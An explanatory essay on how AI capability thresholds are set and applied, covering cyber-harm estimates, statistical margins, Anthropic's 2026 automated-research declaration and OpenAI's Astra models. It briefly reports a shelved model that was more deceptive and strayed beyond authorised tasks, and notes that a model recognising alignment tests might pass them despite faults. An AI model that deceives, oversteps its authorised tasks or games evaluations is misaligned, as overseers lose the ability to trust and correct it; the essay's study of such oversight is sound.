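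Drafters also have to decide what to compare a model with. If each new model adds $0.9 billion a year compared with the one before, ten releases add $9 billion a year without any of them crossing a $1 billion limit. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For example, OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But each year it gets harder to estimate what would have happened without newer AI.

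### An estimate for cyberattacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make these estimates. Analysts choose attack scenarios, break them into measurable parts, estimate the harm without AI, and pick indicators such as test scores. Experts then estimate how much AI changes each part, giving a most likely value and a range. A computer then draws many random values from those ranges to show how widely the total could vary.

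Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a simpler version to the leading companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, they define:

> expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack. This total is then multiplied by an exposure factor that reflects how openly the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers and 2 if the company publishes the weights.

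Take ransomware attacks on large firms. In the version without AI, there are 50,000 attempts a year, half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. Anterola and colleagues assume that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. They do the same for nine other types of attack, the four most sophisticated of which share a row here:

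| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login details | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware, small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
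| Ransomware, large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four sophisticated types | About 160 | 0.1–1% | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. They estimate that publishing the weights would cause $135.8 billion of harm a year, public access with safety filters $39.3 billion, and access for vetted customers $0.32 billion.

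Only two of the inputs have much outside evidence. One is the estimated $500 billion annual cost of cybercrime without AI, which comes from an analysis of victim surveys and security spending and has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other is the 60% success rate against large firms, which is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's undefended simulated network, "The Last Ones". When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each stage of an attack on a large firm, they get 8.4% instead.

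They chose the remaining inputs themselves: how to divide the $500 billion among types of attack, how many attempts AI adds, the other success rates and the exposure factors. They describe these as placeholders until someone collects better data. They also use single values where Murray and colleagues would use ranges.

Some of their simplifications make the total too high and others make it too low. They count no benefit to defenders, although AI can also help block phishing and fraud. If it prevented 75% of the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. But they count only extra attacks. If the model also raised existing attackers' success rate with ransomware against large firms from 50% to 60%, the added harm in that row would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

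Anterola and colleagues are confident only that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, because they estimate it at $13.6 billion even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion a year. But this check varies only the cost of cybercrime. At $100 billion a year, the added harm would fall below $1 billion if AI added less than about a fourteenth of the attempts they assumed. The comparison with Californian law is also loose, since the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident and most of the estimated harm comes from many small crimes.

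### Working back to a score

The same arithmetic can convert a tolerable level of harm into a maximum test score. The two types of attack on large firms would cause $30 billion of harm if all 7,500 extra attempts succeeded. To keep the harm from these attacks below $1 billion, the success rate has to stay below 1/30, or 3.3%. If only vetted customers could use the model, the exposure factor for these attacks would be 0.009, and even a model that always succeeded would add $0.27 billion of harm. Anyone who derives a threshold from harm therefore has to state how the company will release the model.

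The full calculation doesn't produce a usable score. A model that never completed the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, almost all of it from the first four rows. If we took the figures literally, public access to much weaker models would already be intolerable.

Anterola and colleagues justify their proposed threshold differently. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated network, because no model did so before 2026. They say the rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. The threshold may be a sensible point to add safeguards, but it isn't based on a decision about how much harm is tolerable.

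The rule also lets a single lucky run decide the result, which its confidence interval is supposed to prevent. It takes effect when the lower end of the interval for the success rate is above zero, and with the specified method, that happens whenever the model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten, the lower end is 0.25% at 95% confidence. If the rule required a lower end above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten to trigger it.

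### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues could not use past biological attacks to estimate any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate, and the death toll is hypothetical.

They divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of completing each. Models already score close to the maximum on tests of the planning stage, while some later stages depend more on materials and practical skill. Raising the chance of completing one stage from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance of success by only a ninth, but raising it from 5% to 10% doubles the overall chance. A test that covers only planning could therefore miss the changes that increase the overall chance most. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, is still hard enough for current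 models, and has been checked by several groups.

They instead offer a template in which the threshold would apply when experts' estimates imply that AI has raised the overall chance of success by a set factor, such as two, mainly through the practical stages. Experts would have to supply the missing estimates.

For automated research, they propose acting when a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the past trend for at least three months. They don't use expected harm here because nobody can yet model how automated research would cause harm.

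### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues object to treating a model as dangerous on one side of a cutoff and safe on the other. They propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. When someone enters new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others.

Phishing is a simple example. In one cited experiment, 54% of people clicked on a link in a message that AI had personalised, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose that AI personalises 10% of phishing messages and that filters stop 90% of messages of both kinds. The chance that a message gets a click is 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.12), or 1.6%. If the AI share rises to half, the chance roughly doubles, to 3.3%. An investigator can also reason backwards from a click to the kind of message that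 caused it. With a 10% AI share, a third of the messages that people clicked on were personalised by AI.

A network's main advantage over the expected-harm formula is that it can include connections between causes. For example, AI might make messages both more persuasive and harder to filter. Anterola and colleagues treat each type of attack separately, although they acknowledge that stolen login details can lead to ransomware. The disadvantage of a network is the number of estimates it requires. A variable with five inputs, each with three possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 243 combinations, and experts would have to guess many of them.

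A network could support a rule such as "act if there is more than a 10% chance of $1 billion in added harm", but lawmakers would still have to choose both numbers. Jackson and colleagues propose no numerical threshold and accept that what counts as intolerable is for society to decide. There is also no agreed method for building these models. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no consensus on what that means.

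### A margin for sampling error

Suppose a regulator has settled on a limit of 50% success at a certain kind of task. A developer tests its model on 100 independent tasks of that kind. The score will differ somewhat from the model's true success rate, depending on which tasks happen to be in the sample. The standard error, the typical size of this difference, is:

> √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

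For a one-sided 95% margin, the regulator multiplies the standard error by 1.645, which gives about 8 points, and acts at a score of 42% or higher. A model whose true success rate is 50% then has less than a 5% chance of scoring too low to trigger the rule.

The margin also causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40%, well below the limit, would trigger the rule about 38% of the time. A larger test reduces this problem. With 400 tasks the regulator can wait until the measured rate reaches 46%, but with ten it must act at about 24%.

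The burden of proof matters just as much. If the regulator had to show with 95% confidence that a model was over the limit, it could act only at 58%. The 95% threshold is also a convention, and a regulator should choose the confidence level by weighing the consequences of a missed hazard against those of a false alarm.

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks form 20 groups of five similar tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The test is then only as informative as 33 independent tasks, and the regulator should act at about 36%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses a more cautious formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would lower the trigger from 42% to 38% in the original example. The paper acknowledges that such caution could force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

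A very low limit leaves little room for a margin, so the developer may need a long run of tests with no dangerous result. The limit derived earlier was a 3.3% success rate. To have less than a 5% chance of passing a model with that true rate, the regulator would need to see it fail 89 independent attempts in a row, while AISI typically made ten.

Kaur (2026) makes the same point about harmful answers in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Ruling out a harmful-answer rate of 1% by the 5% standard takes 299 test results, all clean. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used for testing, contains 520 requests.

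Kaur argues that better testers can help more than longer tests. For example, if a team can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, then a failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. These rates are invented, and a developer would have to measure the team's real rates before relying on a failed attempt as evidence of safety.

### Errors that the margin does not cover

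The 8-point margin allows only for luck in the choice of tasks. Testers may also bring out less of a model's ability than a determined attacker would. If this made scores 15 points too low, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 35% on average, and a trigger at 42% would miss it about 91% of the time. More concrete hints made a difference of about 15 points to GPT-5.5's score in AgentCyberRange.

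A bigger test would make this worse. With 10,000 tasks, sampling error almost disappears and the trigger rises to 49%, but the model still scores about 35%. If testers have measured the gap, the regulator can subtract it and act at about 27% on the 100-task test. A rule should also specify how much computing power the model gets during the test. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% on AISI's simulated network when models could process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million.

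A safety margin can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. Lowering the cutoff on a biology exam would flag more models, but it wouldn't show whether any of them could help a novice in a laboratory. Drafters should write down each allowance separately, as the EPA did for its limit on lead.

### A margin for progress between tests

A developer may test a model, find it below the limit, and then improve it before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to deal with this through a scaling buffer, with tests meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from being dangerous.

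Anthropic could not show that the buffer worked. In October 2024, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. It also extended the time between tests from three months to six because rushed tests might miss some of a model's abilities.

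Even if the sixfold figure had been right, the pace of progress would have determined how long the buffer lasted. Anthropic's later example has a ninefold yearly gain, which is threefold in six months, so a sixfold buffer would last almost ten months. If the pace doubled, the gain would be 81-fold a year and ninefold in six months, so the buffer would run out before the next test.

Some measures also give much less warning than others. Anterola and colleagues list results on AISI's 32-step network for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released between November 2025 and April 2026. The average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 to 22. But neither Opus model ever completed the whole network, so anyone tracking only complete runs would have had no warning before Mythos Preview. A margin for progress should therefore use a measure that rises earlier, such as the number of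 steps completed.

Once a regulator has such a measure, it can estimate the margin from how fast scores rise and how long a response takes. Suppose scores are rising by 3 points a month, the next test is three months away, and new safeguards take another month to install. The regulator should subtract 12 points, which lowers the trigger from 42% to 30%. If progress might be twice as fast, the trigger should be 18%. A developer that tests every month and has its safeguards ready needs a margin of only 3 points at the original pace, so it could keep working without restrictions until its model scored 39%.

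## Deciding when the result is unclear

Even with a safety margin, some results fall too close to a threshold to tell whether it has been crossed. The company or regulator then needs a default rule for what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have faced this problem several times since 2025 and have not always used the same default.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can cross it in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

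1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The new rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

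Researchers often express AI progress as growth in "effective compute". METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines this growth as how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, making it 81-fold (9 × 9).

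Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach 81-fold growth, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling their labour would not triple the pace of discovery.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. The estimate assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that the initial doubling would take four to nine times the labour, and that sustaining it might take about ten times, because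 faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

On the same assumptions, the 2.8-fold gain in a researcher's output that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code counts would speed up overall progress by only about a third. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, so even that estimate may be too high.

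Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which would be enough. But METR's earlier survey suggests caution about such reports, and people may mean different things by them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, even a fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought that very unlikely at the time.

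### February 2026: hard to rule out

Anthropic's previous policy had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It therefore did much of what the threshold required without having to settle whether the model had crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear result when the consequence is a document, but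 it would be much harder to justify if the consequence were a halt.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It also issued a risk report, in which it argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

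METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Anthropic apparently made the right call but did not show why at the time. Anyone auditing such a decision should grade the evidence the company had when it decided, because a correct outcome doesn't show that the decision was well supported.

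### August 2026: "less than a factor of 2"

By its next risk report, Anthropic was judging itself against the new threshold. The report covered the period up to 15 July, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) dates it to 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

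Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic put the acceleration suggested by its early signs at "less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It attributed the 2025 speedup, with some confidence, to causes other than AI, but thought AI had done a lot to sustain the faster pace.

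The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. If a normal year brings ninefold growth, that acceleration brings about 76-fold growth, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those two figures apart. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

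In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Both can be true because the threshold is an early warning that danger may be approaching. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

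Anthropic in effect decided by its central estimate. The estimate was below two, so Anthropic did not declare a crossing, even though its own researchers thought one was plausible.

### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview staff. METR takes no payment for this work, but it relies on AI companies for access to their models and data.

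According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If the normal rate is ninefold growth a year, the interval runs from 17-fold to 729-fold annual growth. The estimate also applies mainly to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than open-ended research.

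Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That index showed an acceleration of about 1.9 once METR included models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. An outside regulator who relied on released models could therefore have reasonably argued that nothing unusual was happening.

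The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration across the industry on three of four measures. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if no research is automated, and the policy's second condition would then not hold. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

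### The share-offering filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had failed to notice an acceleration in time before.
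- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

A day before the last of these, Anthropic published the system card (a safety and capability report) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The two documents are consistent because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the pace of a whole research programme, and the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it only expects.

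In the filing, Anthropic said that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators." By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already finished. A company that has missed one acceleration can't safely assume it will notice the next one as it happens.

The news appeared in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, but it usually faces only criticism for delaying a declaration under its own safety policy. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the timing, but regulators who want prompt declarations should consider attaching similar liability to them.

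### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Cotra thinks the policy's two requirements had been met. In Cotra's reading, METR's report shows that progress is about twice as fast as before and that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report.

In November, Anthropic's position was that it expected this but had not yet observed it. The measurements support that caution, since METR's interval includes values well below two and the index figure of 1.9 is slightly below two. The comparison period is another reason for caution, because if Anthropic is right that progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, and the faster pace lasted for three model generations, progress would have to reach twice that pace to meet the policy's first condition.

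The third condition is also open to dispute. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a steady or slowing rate of progress as a crossing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI doubled the rate once and then only made up for ideas getting harder to find, progress would be fast but would not keep accelerating. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

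Cotra's reading seems somewhat stronger for October than for July, because the later estimate is closer to two and includes more unreleased models. But the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers who were inclined to think the threshold had not been crossed were judging July.

### What the declaration changed

Very little changed immediately. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", with further reports to come.

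Under its policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research at this threshold into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It plans to check Claude's tendencies systematically and to have an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic had already launched the security research by April.

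It recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry. Developers should make a convincing argument that no malicious insider with full access, not even the chief executive, could use the models to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone. It would delay its own development if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors could make a convincing safety argument. Neither condition is met in a close race between companies that distrust one another. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly concludes from the October filing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, although it will let outside evaluators work inside the company.

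The clearest procedural consequence of crossing the threshold is outside review, but the policy leaves room for dispute about when that review is compulsory. It requires a full review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. Anthropic has declared that its programme crossed the threshold but that its newest released model did not, so it could argue that no model has triggered the compulsory review yet. Its stated plans at the threshold include outside review anyway, so the review may well go ahead, but a drafter should avoid letting a duty depend on whether the threshold applies to a programme or a model.

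### What the redactions hid

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will perform, the kind of evidence Anthropic based its declaration on. The filing also doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration.

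Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a serious reason, because publishing a method for faster AI research could make the danger arrive sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much was removed for each purpose.

The arrangement did give outsiders some protection. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that an independent group saw more of the evidence and still found the answer uncertain, but they can't check its reasoning. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full material. A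 less confrontational option would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence and reach its own estimate before seeing METR's.

### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI found that the model Astra "may" meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

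Neither ExploitBench nor OpenAI's follow-up test on newer flaws directly measures what a model could do against many well-defended systems. Testers can't responsibly test this on real hospitals or power grids, so OpenAI's leadership had to make a judgment.

OpenAI would have had to halt development if it had definitely found that Astra had reached Critical. Because Astra only might have reached that level, OpenAI instead imposed the limited training pauses described earlier, then released the model on 3 September with extra safeguards.

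A partial response to a partial finding is reasonable in principle, because it limits the damage if the model is dangerous and is less disruptive than a full halt if the model is safe. But outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI complied, because that depends on whether "may" counts as reaching Critical. If it does, the company arguably did too little; otherwise, it did more than it had to.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026).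 OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

GPT-6.1 had to meet a standard of behaviour before release, so any doubt counted against releasing it. OpenAI shelved the model when it fell short, without having to show that it could cause a catastrophe. Such a standard is easier to apply than a capability threshold, where a company has to decide whether a model has an ability using tests that may not reveal it. But the standard protects people only against faults that the tests can find, and a model that recognises an alignment test might pass it despite its faults.

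### An earlier precaution: Claude Opus 4

The clearest example of a company acting on doubt alone is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It had not determined that the model did cross the threshold, but it still turned on its ASL-3 protections, which include filters for dangerous requests and tighter security.

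Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company. Since October 2024, it had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold, instead of a fixed set of tests. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than necessary.

Later evidence suggests that an answer would have taken a long time to get. Even the laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom had access to Opus 4, left it unclear how much the models helped. A company that had promised to add filters only after a positive result would have had no clear reason to add them.

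But deciding to act did not ensure protection. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors without the blocking filters between May 2025 and April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A regulator who accepts safeguards in place of a clear finding about a model's capabilities should therefore check that the safeguards are running everywhere they are supposed to be.

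### Comparing the defaults

These decisions used three different defaults. The table applies each to Anthropic's research threshold and adds a fourth, waiting for proof.

| Default | Example | When it would have led Anthropic to declare a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Act unless the company can rule out a crossing | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | By August 2026, when its private report called a crossing plausible |
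| Act on a forecast | The share-offering filing | 10 November 2026, or earlier if it had made the forecast sooner |
| Act on the central estimate | The August risk report | Borderline in November, with estimates of 1.9 and about 2 |
| Act only on proof | None of these cases | Not by November, since the interval went down to 1.3 |

The choice makes a large difference when a measure is imprecise. METR's interval runs from about two-thirds of its central estimate to one and a half times it. If later estimates are equally uncertain, a company that acts unless it can rule out a doubling would act once its central estimate reached about 1.3, while one that waits for proof of a doubling would act only at about 3.1. In Anthropic's example, those estimates correspond to growth of about 19-fold and more than 800-fold a year.

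Acting on the central estimate means acting only when a crossing is more likely than not. By the formula for weighing mistakes, that is right only if missing a crossing is exactly as bad as declaring one falsely. With a 90% interval, acting unless a crossing can be ruled out means acting when its chance is above 5%, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Waiting for proof means acting only when the chance is above 95%, which is right if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. For the measures Anthropic plans at this threshold, such as keeping better logs, it is hard to see how a false alarm could be worse than a miss.

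The main drawback of acting unless a crossing can be ruled out is that the same restrictions may eventually apply to every new model, including those that are safe enough. Once a test saturates, it can no longer show that any leading model is below the threshold, and Anthropic was already finding this difficult to show in February. Users then lose some legitimate help, and the company loses a reason to investigate further because it has already accepted the restrictions. A regulator can limit this problem by funding harder tests and allowing the developer to lift a restriction when one of them gives a clear negative result.

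A forecast gives people more time to prepare, which matters most when safeguards take longer to build than the next model. But forecasts are easier to distort than measurements. A company could predict slow progress to avoid regulation, or fast progress to attract investment. To discourage this, a regulator could require a dated, numerical forecast, such as "effective compute will grow at least 81-fold in the next 12 months", and have an outside evaluator keep it confidential and score it later. If the growth didn't occur, the company could drop the extra measures, and everyone would know better how much to trust its next forecast.

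A rule can also set different defaults for different consequences. It could require outside review and full logging unless the developer rules out a crossing of the threshold, but restrict training only when the central estimate or a tested forecast exceeds it. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to undergo a full outside review in August 2026, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 would have affected only whether training was restricted.

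## Writing a threshold that survives a change in the science

Even a rule with sensible defaults depends on tests and definitions that will go out of date. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The second change came a week before the cut-off date of the risk report in which Anthropic applied the new wording. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Both changes may have been improvements, but Anthropic was rewriting a rule it also had to obey.

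A drafter can decide in advance who may revise each part of a rule and on what evidence, but can't prevent revisions and shouldn't try. Congress tried with the Delaney clause, which left food regulators applying a 1958 theory of cancer.

### Three layers

The parts of a threshold go out of date at different speeds. People will still want to prevent mass deaths in 2040, whereas a particular biology exam may be useless within a year. Each part should therefore go in a legal document that is about as easy to change as that part needs to be:

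| Layer | Contents | Who can change it | Grounds for a change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The harm, the consequences, and the default when a result is unclear | Lawmakers | A change in what the public will accept | Years |
| Regulation | The construct, including how much extra danger counts | The regulator, after public comment | Evidence that the definition misses a real route to the harm or covers a harmless one | 6 to 12 months |
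| Schedule | The indicator, the test method and the level | An expert panel, subject to the regulator's veto | Evidence that a test has leaked, saturated or stopped predicting the criterion | 1 to 3 months |

The level is the hardest part of a threshold to set, because it combines a scientific question with a value judgment. Suppose a regulation covers any model that doubles novices' success in the laboratory. Experts can work out which exam score for the model corresponds to a doubling, and adjust that score when the exam changes. But if they decided that a tripling was acceptable, they would be changing how much danger the public has to live with. The expert panel should therefore be free to change the level only to keep the tolerated risk the same.

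The main weakness of layering is that whoever chooses the test can make a strict statute ineffective by picking one that no model ever fails. One protection is to let outsiders petition the panel with contrary evidence and require the panel to answer by a fixed date.

### How existing laws handle updates

The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. Article 51 contains both the construct, "high-impact capabilities", and the level of 10^25 operations. But it lets the European Commission change the level and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a measure the Commission writes under powers granted by the main law. The Commission must first consult national experts. The delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period to six months.

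A compute threshold can become outdated in the six months between its adoption and its taking effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after six months a developer needs only 58% as much compute (1/√3) to build an equally capable model. A threshold that was right at 10^25 when the Commission adopted it would need to be about 5.8 × 10^24 by the time it took effect.

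The Act also lets the Commission make exceptions to an outdated threshold, one model at a time. It can accept a developer's rebuttal for a model above the threshold, or designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Designations are based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can also amend these criteria by delegated act. A developer can ask for a designation to be reassessed only after six months and with new reasons. These provisions let the EU use a crude measure without treating it as final, although case-by-case decisions are slow and the scientific panel can't change anything itself.

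California and New York have put the layers in roughly the opposite order. They wrote the indicator and level into statute, at 10^26 operations, and left each company to define dangerous capabilities. California has twice considered a more flexible approach. *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but according to the California State Assembly, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report to the Legislature.

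The first of those reports is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider factors including whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those factors favour training compute over any test of a finished model. Training compute is suitable for deciding who must file reports, but not for measuring danger. The review does not cover companies' own capability thresholds.

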